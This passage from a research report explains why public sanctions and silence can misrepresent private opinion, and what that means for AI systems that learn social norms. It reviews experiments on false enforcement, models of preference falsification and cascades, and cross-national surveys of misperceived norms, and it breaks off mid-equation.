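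The second experiment replaced the wine with a text that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense. Willer and colleagues attributed it to an invented Harvard professor and asked 76 students at a public university to grade it. Sixteen graded it privately and gave it an average of 1.56, between a C and a D. The other sixty graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, and gave it an average of 2.73, about a B minus. A sixth reader then criticized the text harshly. When the students graded one another's judgment, those who had praised the text marked the critic down, but again only in public. In private they graded the critic about the same as the readers who had agreed with them, whereas the wine tasters had privately sided with the critic.

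False enforcement hides a person's real opinion only if other people think it is sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read the same text and then read about someone who had praised it in a group discussion. Half learned that this person had rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest learned that the person had given both a 5. The students then guessed how the person had rated the text in an earlier confidential questionnaire. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 for the person who had rated the critic lower and 6.31 for the person who had rated both equally. Students who disliked the text themselves were no more suspicious than the others.

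People treat criticism of a dissenter as better evidence of conviction than agreement alone. A norm learner that gives more weight to sanctions than to compliance relies on the same assumption and would be wrong about the same people. The assumption is usually reasonable, since most people who enforce a rule presumably believe in it. Willer and colleagues suggest that sincere enforcement of popular norms makes all enforcement look credible, which benefits unpopular norms.

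The experiments have important limits. They concern judgments of wine and prose, which differ from rules of conduct, and the students gave up nothing by criticising someone. Willer and colleagues inferred private opinions from anonymous grades because they thought asking directly would push people to be consistent. The experiments also don't show whether the critics were consciously trying to look sincere.

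The effect also seems to require that people be somewhat unsure of their own opinion. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine itself, but the students still graded it well below the untainted wine. The office staff may likewise join in criticizing someone for leaving at five more readily if they are a little unsure whether it is all right.

### When criticism looks suspicious

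Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that others often notice when people use criticism to hide their own views. During China's Cultural Revolution, for example, people who accused others of disloyalty to Mao were often suspected of protecting themselves. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue that criticism arouses suspicion only when people have reason to fear a credible accusation and the critic spoke up without being asked.

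They tested this with stories about six new students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. Five publicly oppose a ban. The sixth supports one, as the organiser has accidentally revealed from his confidential questionnaire. The organiser then announces that two questionnaires favoured a ban, so one of the five must privately support it. In the first experiment's version, which had 509 American participants, the exposed student also mutters that he knows who it is.

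In some variants, the organiser asks the students to evaluate one another's opinions, starting with student 6. In others, student 6 attacks the exposed student's opinion unprompted, or says nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that student 6 had secretly favoured a ban.

| What student 6 does | With a threat of accusation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the exposed student when asked | 4.62 | 4.23 |
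| Calls all opinions equally valid when asked | 6.74 | 6.32 |
| Criticises the exposed student unprompted | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| Stays silent when nobody has asked | 4.77 | 5.47 |

The right-hand column comes from a second experiment with 574 people, in which the students had never met and nobody claimed to know the secret supporter. Criticism looked sincere if someone had asked for it, and unprompted criticism looked suspicious only when there was a threat of accusation. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's explanation is that a bystander can always claim not to have noticed an offence, so people wonder why anyone would go out of their way to condemn it.

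In a follow-up test, when a student interrupted to say how much he was enjoying the discussion, participants found him even more suspicious than a critic. This complicates the explanation above, because some of the suspicion may fall on anyone who attracts attention while the group is looking for a culprit.

These results narrow the claim of Willer and colleagues without overturning it. Their wine tasters and readers all had to grade one another, so their criticism was always prompted. In the office, nobody is hunting for secret early leavers, and the jokes probably pass as sincere. Appraisals hide insincerity even better, because managers are asked for an opinion and seem to approve if they decline to criticise. Appraisals and reviews are attractive data for a norm learner because nearly everyone has to give one, but they are also where insincere criticism is most convincing.

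Kim and Zuckerman Sivan suspect that requests to judge other people are fairly rare, and that norms may often be underenforced as a result. Someone who sincerely objects may keep quiet to avoid looking like a hypocrite. But their participants only judged other people's behaviour, so the experiments don't show that people who object actually keep quiet.

### How a few believers can recruit everyone else

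Criticism puts pressure on everyone who hears it, even if each critic is only protecting their own reputation. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, built a computer model of the effects of this pressure. In the main case, five of the 1,000 agents are true believers in a norm and the other 995 are sceptics who privately oppose it. Each agent decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to press its neighbours to comply or to deviate. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and none of them press their neighbours.

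For a sceptic, the model depends on three quantities:

- P is the net pressure to comply. It equals the number of neighbours pressing for the norm, minus the number pressing against it, divided by the total number of neighbours.
- S is the strength of the sceptic's conviction, which varies evenly across sceptics from just above 0 to 0.38.
- K is the extra cost of enforcing a norm on top of complying with it, set at 0.125.

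The sceptic complies if P > S, and also presses others to comply if P > S + K. Suppose each sceptic has eight neighbours. If those pressing for the norm outnumber those pressing against it by two, about a third of sceptics will enforce it. A margin of three is enough for two thirds of them, and a margin of four for almost all.

True believers always comply, but they enforce the norm only while more than an eighth of their neighbours are deviating. Sceptics who still deviate can press others to deviate too, but only if their own convictions are fairly strong and enough of their neighbours are complying. As compliance spreads, believers have less reason to enforce the norm, while sceptics who pretend to believe in it come under more pressure to enforce it.

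Suppose first that everyone can see everyone. Five believers among a sceptic's 999 neighbours create a pressure of about 0.005, which is enough to make about 13 of the 995 sceptics comply, on average. But enforcement requires a pressure above 0.125, so no sceptic starts to enforce and the process stops. The believers have little effect until they make up about a third of the population. If everyone began by enforcing the norm, however, nobody would want to be the first to stop, so universal enforcement could last.

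Now suppose that agents can see only their eight nearest neighbours. If the five believers live far apart, a nearby sceptic sees only one of them and faces a pressure of 0.125. The sceptic may then comply but, again, won't enforce the norm. If the believers live side by side, however, some sceptics have three as neighbours and face a pressure of 0.375. Two thirds of sceptics would begin to enforce the norm at that level. Their own neighbours then face more pressure, and enforcement spreads outwards to the whole population.

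Once the norm has spread, the believers see no more deviance and stop enforcing it. In the run that Centola and colleagues plot in detail, all the sceptics end up enforcing the norm and none of the true believers do. An observer who assumed that agents enforce the norm only if they believe in it would be wrong about all 1,000 agents.

Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. A sceptic surrounded by believers gets a false picture of the population, and wider contacts correct it. When they replaced more than about 1% of the local ties with random long-distance ones, cascades became smaller and less frequent. Above about 10%, cascades stopped. A norm learner with access to a whole firm's messages sees far more than any employee, but this would help only if it read the messages before the cascade, because afterwards the criticism is the same everywhere.

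With these settings, the office's four sincere objectors, a fifth of the staff, would struggle to start a cascade if everyone could hear everyone else, but would do better if the four worked in one corner. The thresholds depend on the numbers Centola and colleagues chose, but the broad pattern is fairly robust. Cascades still occurred when they added five equally stubborn opponents of the norm. When they made decisions partly random, cascades could begin with no believers.

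They also let sceptics come to believe in the norm after enforcing it for long enough. This made the norm collapse, even though more people now believed in it. The converts no longer had anything to prove, so they stopped criticising others, and the remaining sceptics felt free to deviate.

*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014) offers another reason to expect insincere enforcement where norms are strong. It simulates a population with two groups that prefer different behaviours. In one version, agents punish anyone whose behaviour differs from their own public behaviour, even if they privately prefer something else. In the other, agents punish according to their private preferences. Punishment based on public behaviour was better at establishing a shared norm. When the larger group made up only 60% of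 the population, punishment based on private preferences could fail completely. This is probably because agents who have given in to the other group's norm then help to enforce it, whereas agents who punish according to their private preferences keep punishing those who follow it.

Such models show what false enforcement could do, but not how often it happens. Merdes objects that false enforcement is hard to detect outside the laboratory, and finds no evidence of it in the empirical studies of pluralistic ignorance that he reviews. In his rival model, which leaves it out, people join a growing social network and infer the norm from the behaviour they see, and perceived norms can still lag behind changing preferences. The experiments on wine and prose show that people are capable of false enforcement, but Merdes is right that an unpopular norm does not prove that it is happening. The staff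 could be staying until six only because they see each other stay, although that would not explain the insincere jokes.

### Why people keep quiet

The best-known theory of self-censorship comes from German opinion research. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation more than being wrong, so they keep watching which opinions are gaining or losing support. They talk freely when they think their side is winning and stay quiet when they think it is losing. This makes the winning side sound even stronger, and more of its opponents fall silent.

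Noelle-Neumann tested the theory with surveys in West Germany. Interviewers asked people to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers bring up a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. In 1972, the subject was whether socialism was coming to West Germany. Among people who expected it and welcomed it, 53% were willing to talk, compared with 28% of those who expected it and thought it a danger. The worried group was much larger (388 people against 229), but only about 109 of them would have spoken, compared with about 121 of the hopeful, so a passenger would have heard from roughly equal numbers of each.

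Expectations about future support seemed to matter as well as current support. In 1971, supporters and opponents of recognising East Germany were about equally common, and each side tended to think it had the majority. But 70% of supporters expected their side to grow, compared with 29% of opponents. A learner that treats public comments as a measure of current opinion may therefore be learning people's forecasts.

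The surveys also show that some groups stay silent more than others. Across several topics, 45% of men were willing to join the conversation, compared with 29% of women. The figure was 47% for executives and senior civil servants and 19% for farmers. Even if nobody misrepresented their views, a record of public comments would contain too many comments from executives and too few from farmers.

Some people speak up however unpopular their views are. Noelle-Neumann found two minorities, each between 17% and 25% of the population, that were at least as willing to talk as the majorities against them. One opposed West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and the other supported a prominent conservative politician. She thought a long struggle could reduce a losing side to a hard core that no longer minded isolation. Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010), in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*,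 connect this exception to people's certainty about their attitudes. That would fit the wine pilot, where students who could plainly taste the vinegar ignored the majority.

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of only 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their political opinions and their willingness to express them. That amounts to about 1% of the variation between people. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It rose to 0.34, or about 12% of the variation, when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. An office is probably closer to that situation than to a train full of strangers. Still, most people's willingness to speak up clearly depends on a lot besides how much support they perceive.

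A spiral is a process over time, so a correlation at one moment also can't show it. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* notes that few studies had tested this part of the theory. Matthes surveyed the same people three times about unemployment, compared changes in the perceived climate with changes in expression, and found support for a dynamic effect.

The most vocal group isn't always the largest. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) cites research on Republicans who support childhood vaccines, a majority of their party. When they encounter online discussions dominated by vaccine opponents, they expect conflict and participate less. A system that learned Republican norms from those discussions would mistake a minority view for the majority view in the party.

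### Kuran's account of preference falsification

Spiral of silence theory explains why people withhold their views, but not why they express the opposite ones. The economist Timur Kuran addressed this second question in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". This is broader than a private attitude because it includes mere wants.

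Kuran distinguishes three things that a person can gain or lose by taking a public position:

- intrinsic utility, which comes from what the group ends up doing;
- expressive utility, which comes from being true to oneself;
- reputational utility, which comes from how others respond.

In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the outcome, so people mostly weigh self-expression against reputation. They falsify their preferences when the reputational gain is larger than the discomfort of pretending. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that this discomfort is real, though it varies between people and situations. People who pretend therefore have a reason to stop as soon as they safely can.

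This can make public opinion collapse suddenly. Suppose that each of the sixteen staff who accept leaving at five would say so once enough others had. One needs to hear one other person say it, another needs to hear two, and so on up to sixteen. At first, nobody speaks. If a new employee then announces that everyone should go home at five, the person who needs one joins in, then the person who needs two, and soon all sixteen have spoken. But if the person who needed three had needed four, only three people would have spoken, including the newcomer.

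Before the new employee arrived, the sanction record would have looked the same in both offices. A norm learner can therefore infer little about how secure a rule is from a long history of one-sided criticism. Kuran uses this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

### Pretending, silence and honesty in one equation

Gavrilets and colleagues bring these ideas together in a model in which people choose between honesty, silence and pretence, and their attitudes and beliefs about one another also change over time. It describes a population choosing between an old norm and a new one. A person's utility, meaning how attractive an option is to them, is

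u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

The symbols mean the following:

- x is what the person does in public. It is 1 for backing the new norm, −1 for backing the old one and 0 for staying silent.
- y is the person's private attitude, from −1 for complete support of the old norm to 1 for complete support of the new one.
- ỹ is the person's belief about the average attitude in the population, on the same scale. This is the perceived norm as that person sees it.
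- b is the material or social benefit of backing the new norm. Backing the old one loses the same amount.
- c is the cost of taking either side in public.
- k₁ is how much the person cares about acting in line with their own attitude.
- k₂ is how much the person cares about acting in line with what they think others believe.

The k₁ term resembles Kuran's expressive utility, and the k₂ term resembles reputational utility. Silence always has a utility of 0, because every term contains x.

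Suppose an office worker mildly favours a new norm of leaving at five (y = 0.4) but believes that colleagues on average favour staying late (ỹ = −0.6). With b = 0 and k₁ = k₂ = 1, defending people who leave at five has a utility of −c + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 − c, and criticising them has a utility of −c − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 − c.

| Public position | Utility if c = 0.1 | Utility if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
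| Criticise people who leave at five (x = −1) | **0.1** | −0.1 |
| Say nothing (x = 0) | 0 | **0** |
| Defend people who leave at five (x = 1) | −0.3 | −0.5 |

This person publicly backs the rule they reject when the burden of taking sides, c, is below 0.2, and stays silent when it is above 0.2. Their attitude and their belief about their colleagues are the same in both cases.

The strength of a person's attitude matters too. If c = 0.1 and everything else stays the same, people who favour leaving at five will criticise it if y is below 0.5, say nothing if y is between 0.5 and 0.7, and defend it if y is above 0.7. So the false sanctions come from people who mildly object to the rule, and the silence from people who object more strongly.

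A colleague who sincerely supports staying late, with y = −0.4 and the same belief about others, gets a utility of 1 − c from criticizing, which is 0.7 even at the higher value, c = 0.3. At that value, the sincere supporter speaks and the mild opponent doesn't. The record is then one-sided even though every sanction in it is honest, so checking whether critics mean what they say would not reveal the problem.

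### Misperception without silence or deception

After each round of choices, the people in Gavrilets and colleagues' model revise their beliefs about others. Part of the revision is a form of projection, which moves ỹ towards the person's own attitude. Another part comes from observation. If p is the share of people publicly backing the new norm and q the share backing the old one, the average visible position is

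x̄ = (p − q) / (p + q)

and the new belief is

ỹ′ = ỹ + α₂(y − ỹ) + β₂(x̄ − ỹ) + γ₂b

where α₂, β₂ and γ₂ set the strength of projection, observation and the new norm's benefit. Silent people drop out of x̄. If four of the twenty staff back staying late and the other sixteen say nothing, x̄ is −1, just as if all twenty had backed it. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier would instead count the sixteen as approving of people who leave at five. Neither method can tell whether they agree with the critics.

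Private attitudes also move towards the person's own public behaviour and the visible average, and the new norm's benefit pulls them towards that norm. Someone who keeps criticising people for leaving at five may gradually come to believe that leaving at five is wrong. In the simulations, preference falsification declines and eventually disappears. Unlike in Centola and colleagues' model, converts can't bring down the norm by ceasing to enforce it, because enforcement isn't a separate decision in this model.

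As in the rush-hour version of the office, people in this model can misjudge one another without any pretence or fear, but here the cause is that private attitudes and beliefs about others change at different speeds. Others can't see that someone has started to favour a new norm until that person's behaviour changes, and the first few people to switch barely affect the average that others see. Even after behaviour has changed, people revise their beliefs only part of the way each time.

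A simplified case shows how long this can take. Suppose everyone in the office now favours leaving at five and says so, which makes x̄ = 1, but each person still starts with ỹ = −0.6. If we ignore projection and benefits, and people close a tenth of the gap between belief and observation each round, their belief rises to −0.44, then to about −0.30, −0.17 and −0.05. For four rounds, they still think their colleagues on average favour staying late, and ỹ rises above zero only in the fifth.

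In the full simulations, the gap between attitudes and beliefs grows, then shrinks. It peaks earlier and higher in "loose" societies, which tolerate deviance, than in "tight" ones, which have strict norms and change more slowly. Gavrilets and colleagues recommend different remedies for the two. They also suggest that the lag helps explain why surveys in many countries find that people underestimate support for climate action. However, they chose the link between tightness and the model's parameters on theoretical grounds and have not yet fitted it to data from different cultures.

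A delay of this kind affects a norm learner differently from false enforcement or silence. If people are honest and only their beliefs about each other's opinions are out of date, their recent sanctions and defences are a good guide to what they think. The learner could then judge the group's opinion correctly even though most members misjudge it, and asking them what their colleagues believe would make its answer worse.

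## How often do public norms and private opinion diverge?

People misjudge one another's opinions on most subjects researchers have surveyed, often by 10 to 30 percentage points. They overestimate support for some views and underestimate it for others, but they often still know which side has the majority. The gap that matters most to a norm learner is between what people think and what they visibly punish. Researchers know much less about this gap because few studies have measured both.

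### Drinking and segregation

The classic measurements come from surveys of Princeton undergraduates about campus drinking, published in 1993 by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes the surveys in detail because it rebuilds them as a test for AI models that simulate human participants. In the first survey, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking on an 11-point scale, then rated the average student's comfort. Their own ratings averaged about 5.3, while their ratings of the average student averaged about 7. If the sample was typical, at least one figure must be wrong, because the average student's comfort is the average of all students' own ratings. A survey of 242 students that added a question about friends found the same pattern, as did a survey of 94 students about the university's ban on beer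 kegs.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998) point out in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that the students also thought their peers were more alike than they were. A student with doubts about drinking therefore expected almost the whole campus to disagree, which is a stronger reason to keep quiet than disagreement from a narrow majority.

Schroeder and Prentice also describe an older survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which comes closer to asking what people consider acceptable. Students read five statements about drinking and picked the one nearest their own view. Almost two thirds chose the moderate view that getting drunk occasionally was all right if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, but over 60% picked one of them as "the general campus attitude".

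If this is an error, the students misjudged which side the majority was on. But a student might take "the general campus attitude" to mean the tone of public conversation, which may well have been permissive. In that case the students described the public norm correctly and disagreed with it.

Hubert O'Gorman's *Pluralistic Ignorance and White Estimates of White Support for Racial Segregation* (1975) found a similar gap in a national survey from 1968. Fewer than one in five white Americans favoured strict segregation, but almost half thought that most white people in their area favoured it. PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion* reports a series of more recent surveys in which more than 5,400 participants underestimated support for diversity.

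### Paying for the climate

The largest study of this kind, which Gavrilets and colleagues cite as a leading example of pluralistic ignorance, covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked people whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

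However, the question is about what people would pay, not what they think people ought to do. The survey also asked whether people in the respondent's country should try to fight global warming, and 86% agreed. But the interviewers didn't ask anyone to guess that figure, so the survey can't show whether people misjudge it.

People can also say yes to an interviewer without paying anything. In a separate American sample, people who said they would contribute gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't, so the answers are related to actual giving. Still, some of the 69% would presumably not pay every month, and a guess of 43% may partly be a reasonable forecast of how many would.

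Questions about climate policy avoid some of these problems. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that Americans underestimate this support by nearly half. Estimates were at least 20% off in every state, and residents of California and New York were as wrong as those of many conservative states. People also underestimated support for a carbon tax within their own state, so unfamiliarity with distant places doesn't fully explain the error.

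The direction of the error varies more for beliefs about the causes of climate change. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* asked people in 11 countries how many others believed that humans were mainly responsible. In seven countries they guessed too low, by up to 12 points in Brazil. In the other four they guessed too high, by as much as 17 points in China. Canadians were only about one point out. But people in all 11 countries overestimated the number of sceptics.

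In China, whether people overestimated or underestimated others' belief in human responsibility depends on which answers are counted. They overestimated how many believed that humans were "mainly" responsible, but underestimated by 29 points how many believed that humans were "partly" responsible. Combining the two categories gives an underestimate of about 12 points.

### Women's rights in 60 countries

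For *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023), Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Some heard the statement "Women should have the freedom to work outside of the home." Others heard a statement about affirmative action, that governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Each person agreed or disagreed, then guessed how many of every 100 men and how many of every 100 women in their country would agree. Bursztyn and colleagues call the share who agree the actual norm. In this report's terms, that share measures private attitudes, and the guesses measure the perceived norm.

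The table gives some of their results. The guesses come from adding the reported errors to the actual figures.

| | Actual support | Average guess | Halfway from actual support to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work, 60-country average | 91.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Freedom to work, men only | 88.2% | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| Affirmative action, 60-country average | 66.6% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Affirmative action, men only | 60.0% | 42.4% | 55.0% |
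| Affirmative action, India | 93.5% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Affirmative action, Czech Republic | 28.4% | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| Affirmative action, women in Poland | 35.3% | 68.5% | 42.7% |

People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in every country surveyed, by between 7 percentage points in Indonesia and 33 in Tanzania. *Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men* supports the Tanzanian result with a study of how men there see their peers. But the average guess was that a clear majority approved. This is the relative kind of pluralistic ignorance, and a learner that adopted the average guess would get the majority view right. In many countries, however, a sizeable share of respondents mistook the minority view for the majority one.

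The guesses about men's support for affirmative action are more of a problem, because an average of 60% of men across the 60 countries were in favour, but the average guess was 42%. People exaggerate the difference between the sexes as well as the size of the minority who hold the less common view.

The error can also favour the less traditional side. In 20 countries, most of them relatively gender-equal, people overestimated support for affirmative action. Only about a third of Polish women supported it, but Poles guessed more than two thirds on average. A learner that relied on these guesses would attribute to Polish women a view that most of them reject. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that support in such countries may have been higher in the past, and that the public hasn't noticed it fall. This would be the lag in Gavrilets and colleagues' model, but nobody had collected the earlier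 data needed to check.

People's beliefs about each other are often wrong, but they still contain plenty of information. In the most gender-equal countries, people judged men's support for affirmative action almost exactly. In the climate survey, people's estimates of willingness to pay were higher in countries where actual willingness was higher, with a correlation of 0.73.

### The pull towards 50%

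Many of these errors have a simple pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues describe it with a model which, if we leave out two of its parts, comes down to

average guess = actual support + λ × (50% − actual support)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, people guess correctly, and if it is 1, they always guess 50%. One omitted part is false consensus, the tendency to think that one's own view is more common than it is. The other is the exaggerated difference between the sexes.

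The last column of the table uses the formula with λ = 0.5. It matches the first average exactly and the affirmative action average to within a point. The formula also explains why the error reverses, because people who guess too close to 50% will underestimate any majority and overestimate any minority. It is less accurate for single countries and for each sex separately, and is far off for Polish women.

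This makes a large gap less informative than it looks. A guess halfway between the true figure and 50% is off by about 20 points when 91% of people agree, but by only 2.5 points when 55% do. In the United States, where support for women's freedom to work rounded to 100%, any guess below that was an underestimate. Researchers also tend to study subjects where they suspect a gap, and near-unanimous opinions that people treat as controversial are good candidates. So a developer can't use the published gaps to estimate how likely it is that a randomly chosen rule, such as one about when to leave an office, lacks support.

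It also matters why people guess wrong. They may be unsure and choose a cautious number, in which case the gap has little to do with what anyone says in public. Or they may hear too much from a vocal minority, perhaps because journalists give both sides equal time, in which case a norm learner could make the same mistake from the same material. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss both explanations, but their survey can't distinguish between them.

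A pull towards the middle can't by itself explain the climate survey's results. It could lower guesses from 69% towards 50%, but not past 50% to 43%. And in the 11 countries where no more than half of people would pay, it should have made guesses too high or about right, but they were too low there as well.

An average guess also hides which groups misjudge public opinion. Lewandowsky and van der Linden (2022), in *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*, describe an Australian study in which about 5% of people denied that climate change was happening. The deniers thought that more than 40% of Australians agreed with them. More than half of the participants correctly blamed humans for climate change, but they thought that only 40% shared their view. If people speak up when they think others agree with them, the deniers had about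 as much encouragement as the people who blamed humans, a group at least ten times as large.

Many smaller studies measure pluralistic ignorance by subtracting each person's own attitude from their guess about others' attitudes, without comparing the guess with the actual distribution of opinion. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, points out a flaw in this score. On a six-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, someone who answers 6 for themselves and 4 for others gets the same score as someone who answers 4 and 2, although only the second person thinks others are on the opposite side. The score can also be large when nobody is mistaken. For example, if one of the office's four objectors correctly said that most colleagues accept leaving at five, that person would seem to be in pluralistic ignorance.

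### Can we trust the private answers?

All these comparisons assume that people tell interviewers what they think. If they don't, the gap might not be real. The Society Pages, a sociology site, discusses a survey in which 21% of students reported drinking on 10 to 29 days or occasions in the past month, but students thought over half of their peers drank that often. The students may have been wrong about their peers, or they may have understated their own drinking, in which case their guesses would be closer to the truth.

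Insincere answers can also hide a gap. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that people who conceal their views from their neighbours may conceal them from a researcher too. If the office staff didn't trust the outsider, most of them might have said that leaving at five was wrong, and the survey results would have matched the jokes.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways. The interviewer's sex did not consistently affect people's answers. In an American experiment with 1,006 people, support for affirmative action was 35% with one method and 32% with another, although only one hid individual answers. An earlier study in Saudi Arabia that concealed answers differently also found little sign of insincerity about women working.

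A further test is less convincing. Some people guessed how many others "will say" they agree, and the rest guessed how many "will truly" agree. The guesses were nearly the same. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that people who shade their own answers would expect others to do so too, and would therefore guess differently for the two versions. But people in pluralistic ignorance typically think they are the exception. An office worker who makes insincere jokes and believes everyone else's are sincere would give the same guess for either version. The test would therefore probably miss the office's pluralistic ignorance, though it can detect insincerity in a community whose members know that others are insincere, like the residents with blue front doors.

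Insincerity is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the 60-country survey, a conclusion that several different checks support. The checks are weaker evidence about surveys on other subjects, particularly those that ask people to admit to something embarrassing.

### How many people keep quiet?

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they hold back. In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023), the political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland tracked a polling question that asks Americans whether they feel as free to speak their minds as they used to. When pollsters first asked it in 1954, while Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists, 13% said they did not. By 2019, the figure was 40%.

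A German survey series shows a similar trend. The Allensbach Institute, which Noelle-Neumann founded, asks whether people in Germany can express political opinions freely or should be careful. The share who said they could speak freely fell from 78% in 1990 to 40% in 2023.

Neither survey question measures whether people keep their views to themselves. Americans were asked to compare the present with the past, so someone who has always kept quiet could truthfully answer that they feel as free as ever. Germans were asked about the general climate, so someone who speaks freely might still answer that others have to be careful.

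Whether the sanction record is misleading depends on how much the rate of silence differs between the two sides. The headline figures don't show this difference, and even an exact count of silent people wouldn't reveal it. Suppose that half of the office's sixteen accepters and half of its four objectors keep quiet, and the rest say what they think. An observer would hear from eight accepters and two objectors, and would get the balance of opinion exactly right. If all four objectors speak, more than three quarters of the accepters have to stay silent before the objectors seem to be the majority.

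Some of the caution may come from overestimating the risk of sanctions. Gavrilets and colleagues cite evidence that Americans greatly overestimate how likely others, particularly people in the opposing party, are to "cancel" someone. Unlike the other misperceptions in this section, this one concerns what people would do to an offender, so it could lead people to censor themselves even if they know exactly what everyone thinks.

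### Who condemns people online?

Social media shows norm learners huge numbers of sanctions, but a small number of people write most of what others read. In *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory* (2024), Claire Robertson, Kareem del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that this makes online norms look more extreme than offline ones. The Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the posts about national politics, which is about 290 times as many per person, on average, as the other 90% wrote. Not all of these posts condemned anyone, so the figure shows only how concentrated political talk is.

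Readers tend to overestimate how many users post abuse. *Americans Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans what share of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was 43%, but the actual share was about 3%, according to the platform's data. People seem to notice how much abuse there is and infer that many users are responsible. A learner that counts comments would make the same mistake. If it counted each account once, it would avoid this error, but it would still learn nothing about people who never post.

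Observers also misread individual posts. For *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), William Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the posts and judged how outraged the users had been. These readers consistently thought the users were more outraged than the users had reported. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

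This is one of the few studies that compare an actual sanction with the attitude behind it, and the mismatch it found is one of degree. Most posters presumably did disapprove of what they criticised, so a learner that only sorted conduct into "allowed" and "forbidden" might draw the right conclusion. A learner that ranked offences by seriousness would have more trouble, especially if developers trained it on readers' judgments of how angry posts were. Posters' own reports of their anger could also be too low, since people may understate how angry they were once they have calmed down.

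In follow-up experiments, Brady and colleagues showed people feeds of posts whose writers tended to seem angrier than they were. These people thought the whole network was angrier and that hostile posts were more acceptable there. So errors about individual sanctions can add up to an error about the norm.

### Comparing sanctions with opinions

Most of the evidence above compares private attitudes with people's guesses about them, which are a poor substitute for a record of sanctions. People base these guesses on news, memory and their own opinions as well as on the sanctions they see. The Polish guesses about women, for example, don't show that Poles publicly criticise opponents of affirmative action.

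A field experiment in Athens provides a more direct comparison. For *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), the economists Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis arranged for people to break two rules in the city's main subway station. Some dropped litter, and others blocked the left side of an escalator, which is supposed to stay clear for people walking. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis recorded whether anyone objected and surveyed passengers separately. Most violations drew no rebuke. Passengers knew the littering rule better than the escalator rule but were much less likely to enforce it.

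Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier, which counts silence as approval, would rate littering as more acceptable in Athens than standing on the wrong side of an escalator. One plausible reason for the difference is that blocking an escalator delays a particular person, who then has a reason to speak up, while litter affects the public as a whole. But people can know a rule without agreeing with it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about private attitudes.

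*Direct and Indirect Punishment of Norm Violations in Daily Life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) examined how people respond when they definitely disapprove. In repeated surveys, 257 people described 1,507 violations they had come across and how they had reacted. They were more likely to confront offenders if they were victims themselves or had more power, and more likely to gossip if the violation was severe or they had less power. An observer who sees only open confrontations would therefore miss many of the worst offences, especially those by powerful people. The office where senior staff take credit for their juniors' work fits this pattern, and an assistant that could read private messages might find the missing complaints in them.

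These two studies show how often people let rule-breaking pass, but they can't measure false enforcement. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis didn't match each rebuke to the private opinion of the person who made it, and Molho and colleagues asked only about conduct that participants considered wrong. The laboratory experiments with wine and the Sokal text remain the clearest evidence that people punish what they privately accept, but they don't give a rate for everyday life. A developer who wants to know what share of an office's criticism is insincere would have to measure it there.

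## Can private opinion be recovered from sanctions or from other evidence?

A count of punishments doesn't separate sincere ones from insincere ones, so two communities with opposite opinions can leave the same record, and collecting more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. A developer who wants to know what people privately think needs other evidence, such as anonymous complaints or surveys that hide individual answers. This evidence can reveal the majority view in a large population if people cooperate, but it can also suggest a gap between public and private opinion where none exists.

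### Three communities

Suppose the members of a community keep getting chances to react to the same kind of conduct, and people who disapprove of it get as many chances as people who don't. Then

r = q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₀

where

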